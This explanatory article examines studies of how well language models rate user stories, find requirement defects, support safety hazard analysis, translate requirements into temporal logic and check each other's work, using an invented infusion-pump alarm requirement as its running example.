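- **Well-formed:** the story names a role and a feature.
- **Atomic:** it asks for only one feature.
- **Minimal:** it contains no extra notes.
- **Uniform:** it follows the same template as the other stories.
- **Unique:** it does not duplicate another story (a program can easily find exact copies, but not the same request in other words).

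Most of the others require judgement. A story should have only one reading, describe a problem without dictating the solution, give a real reason for the feature, read as a full sentence, and be small enough to estimate. The remaining three apply to the whole set, which should be complete and free of conflicts, and whose stories should depend on each other as little as possible.

In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025) divide the work in the same way. They use AQUSA, a rule-based tool built on QUS, for form and language models for meaning. In the journal version, Quattrocchi and colleagues (2026) explain that simple checks cannot capture meaning because it requires interpretation.

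The pump story should pass every check of form. It has one role, one feature and one reason, and the word "high" breaks no rule about sentence structure. The team might then add the hazard that the nurse never mentioned, so that the pump alarms "when line pressure is high or air is detected". A rule that treats "or" as a sign of two features could flag the new story, although it describes a safer pump.

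### How 90% agreement can hide most of the defects

In a hypothetical set of 100 user stories, an expert considers 10 defective. A model flags four of those 10 and four that the expert considers sound.

| | Expert: defective | Expert: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the story | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Model approves the story | 6 | 86 | 92 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The model and the expert agree on 4 + 86 = 90 of the 100 stories, or 90%. Approving every story would also give 90% agreement, because the expert judged 90 of them sound.

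Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The model flags 8% of the stories and the expert flags 10%. If each flagged stories at random at these rates, both would flag the same story 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8% of the time and both would approve it 0.92 × 0.90 = 82.8% of the time, so chance agreement is 83.6%. Their observed agreement is 90%, which gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836), or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the scale that Quattrocchi and colleagues use, 0.39 is "fair", 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial" and anything above 0.8 is "almost perfect".

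Kappa catches a model that approves everything, because such a model would score 0. But it does not distinguish missed defects from false alarms. The model in the table passes six of the 10 defective stories. A second model might flag all 10, plus 21 sound ones. Its agreement with the expert would fall to 79%, but its kappa would be about 0.40, almost the same as the first model's. A pump team should clearly prefer the second model because it lets no defect through, even though it wastes more of the team's time.

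A model with a high kappa can also miss defective stories. A model that flagged eight of the 10 defective stories and no sound ones would have a kappa of 0.88, but the other two defective stories would still reach the programmers and testers.

### Three comparisons of models with experts

Quattrocchi and colleagues ran the largest of the three main comparisons. *LLM-Assisted INVEST Evaluation and Improvement of User Stories* (Hernández-Agüero, Quesada-López and Chaves-Sánchez) repeated an earlier study with a newer model and real stories from a software project in Costa Rica. *DeepQuali* (Trendowicz, Seifert and colleagues, 2026) tried a model at two small German software companies.

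| | Quattrocchi and colleagues | Hernández-Agüero and colleagues | Trendowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 153, for managing a summer camp | 49, for managing student scholarships | Five from each company |
| Human raters | Three of the researchers | Three requirements engineers | Two software engineers per company |
| Models | Ten, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o |
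| Criteria | Five based on QUS, scored 1 to 3 | INVEST, scored 1 to 5 | INVEST and readiness to implement, scored 1 to 4 |
| Prompts | With no rating guide, a short one or a full one | One standard prompt, run six times | Names INVEST but does not define its criteria |
| Agreement | Kappa of 0.62 to 0.87 with the full guide | Rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.73, depending on the criterion | Same score on none to all of the five stories, depending on the expert and criterion |

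A rank correlation compares only the order in which two raters place the stories. It can be high even if one rater always gives lower scores, so it is not comparable with kappa.

### The case for reliable ratings

Quattrocchi and colleagues conclude that models can reliably assess story quality when given clear criteria, and their evidence is the strongest so far. The human raters did not know whether an expert, a student or GPT-3.5 had written a story. Claude 3 Opus reached a kappa of 0.81 without any rating guide and 0.87 with the full one. On clarity of language, the criterion that should catch a word like "high", nine of the ten models reached at least 0.85 with the full guide. The models had more trouble judging whether a story describes a problem or dictates a solution, where the best kappa was 0.72.

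Some choices in the study made high agreement scores easier to reach. A disagreement counted only if one rater gave a 1 (unacceptable) and the other a 2 or a 3. This rule makes sense for deciding which stories to reject, but it ignores disagreement about whether a story is acceptable or good.

The raters also wrote the guide while settling their disagreements about the same 153 stories, so it contained their reasoning about the stories that the models then rated. Part of the guide is close to a rule about form, since a story gets a 3 for the clarity of its reason if it gives the reason in a clause such as "so that", and a 1 if it gives none. The pump story would get full marks. A team with new stories and a guide from another project might see lower agreement, and the 0.81 that Claude 3 Opus reached without a guide is probably a better indication of what to expect from that model.

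Several models' kappas were higher than those between the human raters, which averaged 0.74 to 0.78. But the researchers calculated the human kappas from the raters' first, independent ratings, while they compared the models with the final ratings the humans had agreed on. Discussion removes slips and odd judgements, so the final ratings are easier to match. A fair comparison would also measure each person's first ratings against the final ones.

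Quattrocchi and colleagues also report only kappas for the models' ratings, not how many unacceptable stories each model approved. A kappa of 0.87 shows that Claude 3 Opus was very good at this task, but not which kind of error it still made.

### Close scores in Costa Rica

Hernández-Agüero and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 and the experts reached 93.9% to 100% "semantic agreement" on the original stories, depending on the criterion. In the table with these figures, the term means that the model's score was within one point of the experts' median on the five-point scale. (Elsewhere in the paper it means that both scores fall in the same band: low, middle or high.)

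Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement is a lenient test when most scores are high. The experts' median scores were between 4 and 5 on the criteria for which the paper reports them, and GPT-5.1 typically gave a 4. A rater who gave every story a 4 without reading it would be within one point of every 3, 4 and 5, and would reach almost 100% agreement. For the negotiable criterion, semantic agreement was 93.9% even though the scores differed by 0.8 points on average.

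The rank correlations, which are harder to reach this way, were moderate. GPT-5.1 agreed most with the experts on which stories were valuable (0.73) and least on which were independent (0.50). The correlation for testability was 0.53.

GPT-5.1 then rewrote the stories under expert supervision, and all the raters scored them again. The experts' median rating was 5 on all six criteria, but the correlations between the model and individual experts fell to between 0.22 and 0.31. The correlations probably fell because nearly every story now had a high score, which left little variation in the ratings.

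When GPT-5.1 and the experts disagreed, the model was usually stricter, especially about independence and size. If the experts were right, most of the model's errors were therefore false alarms. It also proposed splitting five stories into smaller ones, which increased the set from 49 to 65. Hernández-Agüero and colleagues suggest using the model as a conservative check of structure and leaving priorities and negotiation to experts, which seems reasonable given their data.

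### Generous scores for testability in Germany

In the study by Trendowicz and colleagues, GPT-4o tended to rate the stories as more testable than the experts at both companies did, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The model's testability scores matched one expert's on three of the five stories and the other three experts' on none. In the pump project, an error in this direction would let the word "high" pass as testable.

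The model did much better on value, where it matched one expert on all five stories, two others on four, and the remaining expert on none. On overall readiness to implement, it matched each expert on two or three stories.

These results come from only ten stories and four experts, so they can't support general claims about GPT-4o. Trendowicz and colleagues ran no significance tests for this reason and describe the findings as initial. The experts' comments in workshops and surveys are probably more informative than the percentages. The experts found the model's explanations helpful, but some felt that it looked for problems even where there were none. They also pointed out that nobody can judge whether a story is independent without seeing the others, and the model was given only one at a time.

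At one company, the model suggested splitting stories that had several acceptance criteria. A pump story with separate criteria for 79 and 80 kPa could get the same advice, although the extra criterion makes the story easier to test and adds hardly any work.

### Counting the defects that models miss

Two other studies let us estimate how many defects a model misses. Silva (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of User Stories*, compared three models with AQUSA on 182 stories from three industrial datasets. GPT-5-mini found 81% of the defects. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.62, so only about half of its flags were correct. AQUSA raised far fewer false alarms, and 61% of its flags were correct.

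Larger or more expensive models did not help. GPT-5 often reported problems that did not exist, and GPT-4 missed many defects because it flagged problems too cautiously. Silva recommends running AQUSA first to check form and then a small language model to check meaning. This would suit the pump story, which has no defect of form for AQUSA to find.

Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and Berger (2023), in *ChatGPT as a tool for User Story Quality Evaluation*, ran a much smaller test with a version of ChatGPT from March 2023. They gave it 11 stories and seven QUS criteria, which makes 77 yes-or-no judgements, and repeated the test three times. ChatGPT agreed with the human raters on 73% to 75% of the judgements in every run, which looks stable. The number of defects it found was not stable at all. The published percentages imply the following counts:

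| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that match the human raters, out of 77 | 56 | 58 | 57 |
| Failed criteria that ChatGPT recognised, out of 24 | 16 | 15 | 10 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

In the third run, ChatGPT correctly passed more of the criteria that the stories met, but it missed more than half of the failed criteria. The two changes almost cancelled out, so the agreement rate barely moved. The model is now very old and 11 stories is a very small sample, but a team that looks only at agreement could overlook missed failures with any model.

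### Experts disagree too

A model can't agree with all the experts if the experts disagree with each other. In the study by Trendowicz and colleagues, the two experts at each company agreed only weakly, with overall rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.50. They had different roles and very different amounts of experience, and at one of the companies neither expert knew a framework for rating requirements. The expert may therefore be wrong when GPT-4o disagrees with one of them.

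All three engineers in Costa Rica had more than 15 years of experience. Two of them ranked the stories almost identically (0.94), but the third agreed less with both. The gap between GPT-5.1's scores and an expert's also depended on the expert, for every criterion except value.

The researchers who rated the summer camp stories agreed much more closely. Kappa was at least 0.67 for every pair and criterion except one, where it was 0.52. They made agreement easier to reach by ignoring differences between a 2 and a 3, and as specialists they probably understood the criteria in similar ways. Other teams may need practice to agree as closely. *Improving the Writing Quality of User Stories* notes that an industrial trial of QUS required a training session, which a company would have to repeat whenever new people joined.

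A team that wants to evaluate a model's ratings should therefore have at least two people rate the same stories independently. With only one human rater, the team can't tell whether a disagreement comes from the model or from an unclear criterion. On the pump team, for example, one engineer might well accept "high" because the formal requirement will state the threshold, while another rejects it.

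### Do models repeat their own ratings?

Ronanki and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave the same answer in all three runs for only 61% of the judgements. More recent results are much more consistent. Hernández-Agüero and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate each original story six times at a low temperature, which reduces randomness in the model's output. The six ratings were identical for more than half of the 294 combinations of story and criterion, and the average spread between runs was only 0.035 points.

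The spread is the interquartile range, which ignores extreme values. If five runs give a 4 and one gives a 2, the spread is still zero. A few ratings varied a lot, with a spread of up to 1.75 points for how easily a team could estimate a story. GPT-5.1 was most consistent on testability, where its scores had no measurable spread on any story. But those scores correlated only moderately with the experts' scores, and the model often ranked the stories differently.

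Ratings can be less consistent with other models and settings. Silva describes GPT-5 as unstable, and Trendowicz and colleagues observed that at higher temperatures GPT-4o became inconsistent and flagged problems in text that was not in the story. They chose a temperature of 0, as did Quattrocchi and colleagues. This setting makes ratings more repeatable but does not correct wrong ones.

Changing the prompt also changes the ratings. More instructions usually helped, but GPT-4's kappa in the summer camp study was 0.85 with the short guide and 0.78 with the full one. Claude 3 Opus did best with the full guide. A team that switches models or edits its prompt would have to check the ratings again.

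However, inconsistent answers can help a person decide which judgements to check. The figures from Ronanki and colleagues imply that ChatGPT was unanimous on 47 judgements, only seven of which concerned a failed criterion. The other 17 failures were among the 30 judgements on which its answers varied. A person who checked those 30 and the nine that ChatGPT unanimously marked as failures would have missed only two of the 24 failures. This calculation uses one tiny dataset, so it is only a reason to try the method. The method would also work badly with a model like GPT-5.1 at a low temperature, because its answers hardly ever change and so give little indication of which ones are uncertain.

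### Stories that models write

A good score for form is a poor guide to meaning in generated stories as well. Quattrocchi and colleagues had ten models interview a simulated customer and write about 14,000 stories for the summer camp system. AQUSA then checked their form and Claude 3 Opus rated their meaning:

| Writer | Stories with a defect of form | Stories rejected for their meaning |
|---|---|---|
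| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.2% | 33.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4 | 21.1% | 63.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 38.3% | 16.6% |

By the same rating, Claude 3 Opus rejected 9.4% of the experts' stories and 14.6% of the students'. The most common weakness in the models' stories was not explaining why anyone needed the feature. Claude 3 Opus rejected fewer of its own stories than of any other model's, which could reflect better writing, a preference for its own style, or both.

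*Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (2025) found a similar pattern at an IT consulting company. GPT-4 and Llama wrote better-formed stories than the company's analysts, but the analysts' stories had the lowest rejection rate.

In other studies, generated stories scored well on average but had specific weaknesses. Santos, Steinmacher and colleagues, in *AI-Generated User Stories*, had students generate 457 stories with GPT-4o mini. Stories generated with the standard prompt met 82% of seven QUS criteria on average. Sakib, Akhand and colleagues (2026), in *From Reviews to Requirements*, turned reviews of health and fitness apps into 9,000 stories. Human raters found the best of them slightly better than stories by agile experts, but an automatic classifier scored the generated stories lower on independence and uniqueness. A team that generates many stories from similar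 material is likely to find the same request several times.

In *Exploring LLMs Impact on Student-Created User Stories and Acceptance Testing* (2025), two professors rated the work of 15 students without knowing who had used a model. With a model's help, the students' scores for acceptance criteria rose by 88%, while their scores for keeping stories small fell by 24%. Better acceptance criteria would help the pump story most, because the 80 kPa threshold belongs in them. But a rater who checks only whether a criterion is clear and testable would also accept an incorrect threshold of 120 kPa.

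### Summer camps are not infusion pumps

None of these studies identifies its stories as coming from a safety-critical project. The closest examples involve a portal for online health courses, a system for managing vehicle data, and reviews of fitness apps. None of this software controls a device that could injure someone. Quattrocchi and colleagues caution that stories about healthcare or embedded systems may use different language and levels of detail, which could affect how well models rate them.

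The consequences of an error differ too. If a model approves a vague story about camp registration, a developer will probably ask what it means or build a form that someone later has to change. If it approves a story that leaves "high" undefined, a programmer may pick a threshold that looks sensible but is wrong for newborns.

A pump team can run a more relevant test by mixing stories its reviewers once rejected with sound ones and counting how many of the rejected stories the model approves. Even a perfect result would cover only the defects visible in a single story. If someone replaced "high" with 80 kPa in the nurse's story, the model and every expert could give it full marks, but it would still not mention air in the line.

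## Can models find the requirement defects that matter for safety?

A well-written user story can still lead to an unsafe pump, because reviewers can find many dangerous defects only by comparing a requirement with the hazard list, the other requirements or the setting where the pump will be used.

The invented pump requirement reads "A running pump shall alarm if pressure is 80 kPa or more or air is detected." It is clear, but the project could still have any of these problems:

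| Defect | In the pump project | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hazard | No requirement covers a broken pressure sensor | The sensor sticks at 20 kPa, and a blocked line never sets off the alarm |
| Contradiction | Another requirement lets a nurse silence every alarm for two minutes | The programmer has to guess which requirement wins |
| Open limit | No requirement states how soon the alarm must sound | The alarm sounds after ten minutes, and the pump still meets its requirements |
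| False assumption | Everyone assumed that a nurse would hear the alarm | The pump runs in an isolation room with the door shut |

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) quotes FDA's guidance on infusion pumps, which ties the hazards to the pump's design, environment and conditions of use. A story contains very little of this information. The hazard analysis in *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025), a study of a syringe driver, has columns for the hazard, the sequence of events, the hazardous situation and the harm. In the same order, a row for the invented pump might list air in the line, a nurse priming the tube carelessly, air moving towards the patient with no alarm, and an embolism.

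### What standards ask that INVEST does not

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard for requirements engineering, lists nine qualities of a good requirement. A requirement should be necessary, appropriately detailed, unambiguous, complete, singular, feasible, verifiable, correct, and written in the agreed style. Under the standard, the whole set of requirements should also be complete and consistent.

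INVEST shares some of these aims, since a testable story is roughly a verifiable requirement. But under INVEST a story's details should stay negotiable, while a complete requirement already contains its threshold. INVEST also has no criterion for correctness, so a threshold of 120 kPa with no basis in the hazard analysis would not count against a story.

Safety standards also link requirements to harm. Under ISO 26262, car engineers identify hazardous events and rate each for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well people can avoid the harm). They then use a fixed table to convert the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The analysis also produces a safety goal and a fault tolerant time interval, which is roughly how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous. A pump team that did the same analysis would notice that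 it had set no deadline for its alarm.

### A test on requirements from a NASA challenge

Precision and recall measure how well a model finds defects. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real defects, and recall is the share of real defects that the model flags. If the pump's requirements have 10 known defects and a model flags 20 items, five of them correctly, its precision is 25% and its recall is 50%. The other 15 flags are false alarms, and the five defects it missed are false approvals. Recall also depends on who listed the known defects, because it doesn't count any hazard they overlooked.

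In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 13 requirements, taken from a NASA design challenge, for a small robotic arm on the International Space Station. Three evaluators judged each requirement separately and then agreed on a final list of defects. They used the qualities above as criteria, except feasibility and verifiability, which they could not judge from the available information. The models received the requirements, a project description and short definitions of the criteria.

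Across 100 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had a median recall of 33% and a median precision of 48%. Its recall ranged from 13% to 50% between runs with the same prompt. GPT-5 had the highest median recall, 47%, with a precision of 39%. The later GPT-5.5 found only 30% of the defects, so a newer model does not necessarily find more of them.

The published error rates imply how many defects of each kind the evaluators found:

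| Quality that the requirement lacked | Defects | Average share that Claude Opus 4.7 missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed writing style | 10 | 56% |
| Correct | 9 | 91% |
| Unambiguous | 4 | 43% |
| Complete | 2 | 59% |
| Singular | 2 | 71% |
| Appropriate level of detail | 2 | 71% |
| Necessary | 1 | 100% |

Shefa and colleagues stress that the model always missed problems of necessity, but this finding rests on a single defect. The correctness result is better supported and matters more for safety, since a wrong threshold is a correctness defect. Even so, the evaluators judged nine of the 13 requirements incorrect, although other developers had built working solutions from the full set. The evaluators may have applied a strict definition of correctness that a model could not infer from one sentence in a prompt.

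Models did better on 20 requirements that engineering students had written in 20 minutes for a device that fetches books. GPT-5's recall rose to 61% and its precision to 97%. Part of the gain in precision comes from the higher share of defects. The published figures imply that well over half of the judgements in this set were defects, compared with 26% in the NASA set, so a random flag would usually have been right. A pump team's requirements will probably resemble the NASA set more closely, with fewer and subtler defects.

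### Ambiguous wording

When researchers ask models only about ambiguity, the models can instead report defects that aren't there. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) compares clear programming requirements with deliberately ambiguous versions of them. One model's recall was often above 96%, but all the models tended to flag requirements that were complex but clear. They also had trouble locating the ambiguous part. A model with such high recall would probably flag "high" in the nurse's story, but it might also flag "80 kPa or more".

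Specialist terms are harder, because a word can be clear to one profession and vague to another. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) tested four small models on such terms in two public specifications, and the best, GPT-4o-mini, reached an average recall of 75%. The method then generates a question about each term for an expert to answer. This would suit the pump team, because an expert would set the threshold for "high" instead of the model.

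Showing people a model's opinion can change what they count as a defect. *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (2024) had people judge requirements first on their own and then after seeing the model's decision and explanation, and measured the model's precision and recall against both sets of judgements. The second set was closer to the model's own judgements. A study that uses only such later judgements as its reference will therefore overstate the model's performance.

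Using a model may even make reviewers worse at finding defects. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) had 34 students inspect requirements for two video games, once with ChatGPT and once without. One researcher had planted defects such as vague words and conflicting numbers, and three researchers then agreed on the final list. With ChatGPT, the students' F1 score was about 8 points lower, and they saved no time. The uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap, the students used the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and experienced safety engineers may well behave differently. But a team can't assume that a reviewer with a model will find defects at least as well as a reviewer alone.

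### Requirements that contradict each other

Two well-written requirements can contradict each other, and the contradiction is easy to miss when they are many pages apart. *Working Document* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025), a survey of 94 papers, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT found conflicts with 85% precision but only 31% recall. When the researchers combined a language model with a solver, which checks whether the requirements can all hold at once, precision rose to 100% and recall to 83%.

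Models can also be made to argue their case. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looks for contradictions in a long rulebook for the behaviour of an AI model. A plain request, applied to groups of related rules, produced 221 suspected contradictions, of which three were real (1.4%). The improved method reports a contradiction only if the model can supply three things, shown here for the pump:

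1. **A concrete situation in which both rules apply.** A nurse silences a low-battery alarm, and 30 seconds later the line pressure reaches 80 kPa.
2. **An argument that no behaviour satisfies both.** One requirement calls for an alarm and the other for silence.
3. **An argument that nothing else in the document settles the matter.** No third requirement gives a blocked line priority over the silence button.

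This cut the list to 13 reported contradictions, of which five (38.5%) were real. Nobody knows how many contradictions the rulebook contains, so the experiment can't measure recall, but the plain request must have missed at least two. Giving a model the entire rulebook at once produced no confirmed contradictions. The rulebook isn't a safety specification, and product requirements usually have fewer exceptions and worked examples to misread. Still, a nurse can judge a concrete situation in a few seconds, which makes false alarms much quicker to dismiss.

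### Missing requirements and missing hazards

Models can be very good at finding missing requirements when they have something to compare against. Beg and colleagues report a study in which researchers deleted detailed requirements and asked models whether the remaining ones still covered the higher-level requirements. GPT-3.5 found the gaps with a recall of 99.7%. In the pump project, a model could probably detect that "air is detected" has no matching requirement for the air sensor. If the hazard list never mentions air, this comparison can't reveal the missing requirement.

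The hazard analysis therefore matters most, and the largest test of it comes from the car industry. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from real ISO 26262 projects, where certified safety engineers had written the analyses in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case, agreeing about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the disagreements. Every case concerns the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force when it should not, but the traffic, weather and road conditions vary.

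Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, described the hazard in each test case and then rated the risk. They were nearly perfect at naming who was in danger, but scored only about 0.2 out of 1 on the chain of events from malfunction to accident because they left out details such as a slippery road or poor visibility. Another model scored each answer against the engineers' text, and its scores agreed closely with experts' scores on a sample.

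The models may have omitted some details because the input didn't include them. In one published example, the engineers' text has the car driving downhill, but the summary of the scenario doesn't mention a slope. The model also left out the distance to the car in front, 33 metres, which the summary does include.

The risk ratings were poor. The best model reached an average F1 of 0.261 for the ASIL, with rare levels weighted the same as common ones. A program with a few fixed rules reached 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Models rated some risks too high and others too low. In one case, a model did not account for the room a driver still had to brake for a person crossing the road, and gave ASIL D where the experts had B. That would create unnecessary work for the manufacturer.

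The opposite error is more dangerous. Across all models, 14.9% of the cases that needed an ASIL received none. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. A longer explanation may also make a wrong rating more convincing to a reviewer.

SAFARI tells the model which malfunction to analyse, so it doesn't measure whether a model would have thought of it. One way to make omissions less likely is to take the list of questions out of the model's hands. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool for STPA, a method that looks for unsafe commands in a system as well as broken parts. For each command, the tool creates four slots, one for each way in which the command can be unsafe, and the model has to fill every slot or explain why it doesn't apply. For the pump's command to sound the alarm, they would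 be:

- **The alarm never sounds.** The pressure sensor has failed.
- **The alarm sounds when it should not.** Nurses learn to ignore it.
- **The alarm sounds too late.** No requirement sets a deadline.
- **The alarm stops too soon.** The silence button has cut it off.

Working through four slots would expose three of the four problems in the invented project. But the model itself draws up the list of commands. If it leaves out the command to stop the flow when the pump detects air, the tool creates no slots for that command. Tetteh and colleagues also warn that such tools can cite safety standards that don't exist and produce constraints too vague to test. Models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system, but even a long list may omit important ones.

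### Translating a requirement into logic

Instead of asking a model whether a requirement is good, engineers can have it translate the requirement into something more exact and see what goes wrong. One common target is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how a system behaves over time. In LTL, G means "at every moment", F means "now or at some later moment", and → means "if … then". The pump requirement could become either of these:

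> G ((running and (pressure ≥ 80 or air)) → alarm)
>
> G ((running and (pressure ≥ 80 or air)) → F alarm)

The first formula requires an alarm at the moment the pressure reaches 80 kPa, which is too strict for a real sensor. The second is also satisfied by an alarm an hour later. An engineer choosing between them will notice that the requirement sets no deadline.

Structured languages make such gaps easier to see. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) uses FRET, a tool that engineers have applied to aerospace systems, robots and medical devices. FRET requirements have separate fields for the mode of operation, the condition, the component, the timing and the response. A simplified pump entry, with an invented deadline, would read "In infusion mode, when pressure is 80 or more or air is detected, the pump shall, within 2 seconds, alarm." The timing field is optional, though, so someone still has to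 notice when it is empty.

FRET can also check realisability, meaning whether any program could meet all the requirements in every situation. This check would fail if the requirements included both the alarm rule and an unconditional silence button. It would not detect a missing hazard or an incorrect threshold of 120 kPa, because a program can meet requirements that are consistent but wrong.

### How a mistranslation can pass unnoticed

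Computers can check that a logical formula is grammatical, but not that it means what the requirement's author intended. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, call the errors that this check misses "silent failures". They had GPT-4o translate 112 requirements from two aerospace systems into formulas. It identified 98.5% of the basic facts, such as which mode the system is in, but only 49 of the formulas (44%) had the right meaning.

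One requirement covers an aircraft that calculates its attitude from two navigation modules. It must use a weighted average of the two, unless the system switches to a single module or GPS comes back. GPT-4o treated "unless" as a condition to check at each moment. In the reference formula, the average must continue until one of the two events happens. The formulas look similar but differ if the aircraft leaves the two-module mode for any other reason.

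The reference formula has a problem too. As usually defined, "until" in LTL also requires the event to happen eventually. A flight on which neither event occurs would therefore violate the formula, although the original sentence allows it. Evidently, specialists can also miss a small change in meaning.

Ma and colleagues got much better results by splitting the work between the model and a conventional program. The model breaks each requirement into a tree of conditions and time relations, and the program checks the tree and turns it into a formula. Accuracy rose to 88.4%, or about 99 of the 112 requirements. All the formulas were grammatically correct, so the 13 or so wrong ones would look just like the others.

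More recent models may need less help. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 15 requirements five times each. They judged the results good enough to be useful in practice. However, one of their measures counts a success if any of several attempts is correct, which is reasonable only if the team has an expert who can pick the right formula.

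Newcomb and Ochoa also asked the models to explain each formula in plain language for readers who don't know LTL. The explanation may help, but the same model wrote both the formula and the explanation. It could describe a formula that allows an hour's delay as "the alarm sounds promptly", and a reader who can't check the formula would be approving only the description. If engineers then prove that the pump's program satisfies the formula, the proof will be valid, but the alarm can still sound dangerously late.

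### Letting examples expose the mistake

Concrete examples are easier to check than formulas. Suppose a model misplaces the brackets and writes "(running and pressure ≥ 80) or air" as the condition for the alarm. Few nurses could find the error in the formula, but a nurse can say whether a stopped pump with air in the line should alarm, and the answer will show whether the formula or the requirement is wrong.

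*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) tested whether a model can write such examples. The study used Alloy, a language for describing things and the relations between them. It took 43 requirements from four small Alloy models used for teaching: a social network, a production line, a train station and a university's courses. GPT-5 wrote situations that each requirement should allow and others that it should forbid. With a few worked examples in the prompt, 96% of its 258 test cases were valid. Without any, 46% were valid, and most of the failures were due to Alloy's unusual syntax.

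The researchers then ran the test cases on thousands of wrong specifications that students had submitted over the years. Each row gives the average share of wrong specifications per requirement that passed every test:

| Test cases per requirement | Wrong specifications missed |
|---|---|
| 1 allowed, 1 forbidden | 38.1% |
| 2 allowed, 2 forbidden | 17.0% |
| 3 allowed, 3 forbidden | 9.9% |
| 4 allowed, 4 forbidden | 7.5% |
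| 5 allowed, 5 forbidden | 6.4% |

One requirement states that only students can be enrolled in courses. The students' most common mistake was to write instead that no professor is enrolled, forgetting that a professor can also be a student. Two test cases by GPT-5 failed to catch this mistake. A third test case, in which an enrolled person is both a professor and a student, would have caught it.

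These are impressive results for a model that never saw the wrong specifications, but the 6.4% covers only the 35 requirements for which all ten test cases were valid. The excluded requirements probably include some of the most ambiguous ones. For the rule "A professor cannot teach colleagues", GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students did. The rule meant professors who teach a course together. GPT-5 made the same mistake in all three runs of the experiment. When an engineer misreads a requirement in the same way as the model, the model's examples will reinforce the misreading.

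The teaching models are also much simpler than a pump. They describe who may be related to whom, and the experiment involved no deadlines or physical quantities. Cunha and Macedo expect the method to work on real projects too, which in their experience have more requirements but not necessarily harder ones. Even with ten test cases, GPT-5 caught every wrong specification for only five requirements.

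Useful examples for the pump would include a pressure of exactly 80 kPa, a stopped pump with air in the line, and an alarm silenced 30 seconds before a blockage. A model can draft these examples in seconds, but it should not decide what the pump ought to do in each. A nurse can answer that for some of them, and the people responsible for the hazard analysis have to answer it for the rest.

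## Can a second model check the first one's tests?

In Cunha and Macedo's experiment, GPT-5 misread a rule about "colleagues" in the same way as many students, so its examples would have confirmed their mistake. Similarly, a second model that checks the first one's tests can share its misreading and approve incorrect tests.

Suppose a model misreads "80 kPa or more" in the pump requirement as "above 80 kPa". It writes code that does not sound the alarm at exactly 80 kPa and a test that expects no alarm there, so the test passes. If a second model misreads the requirement the same way, it will approve the incorrect code and test.

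The value of a second model therefore depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Suppose each misreads one requirement in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread about one requirement in 10,000. But if half of the first model's misreadings come from wording that also misleads the second, both will misread about one in 200.

### Programs that fail together

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from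 radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million inputs.

The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If they failed independently, the share of inputs on which two or more fail would be

1 − P(no program fails) − P(exactly one program fails),

and both probabilities follow from the programs' individual failure rates. This gives about 126 inputs in a million. In fact two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, ten times as many.

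Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults, so even clear wording may not prevent shared mistakes. They also cautioned that their result came from a single, fairly small program.

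*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents built on models from several companies. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. Programs in different languages and by agents from different companies made this mistake.

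Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the 387, and voting was most useful against outliers like that.

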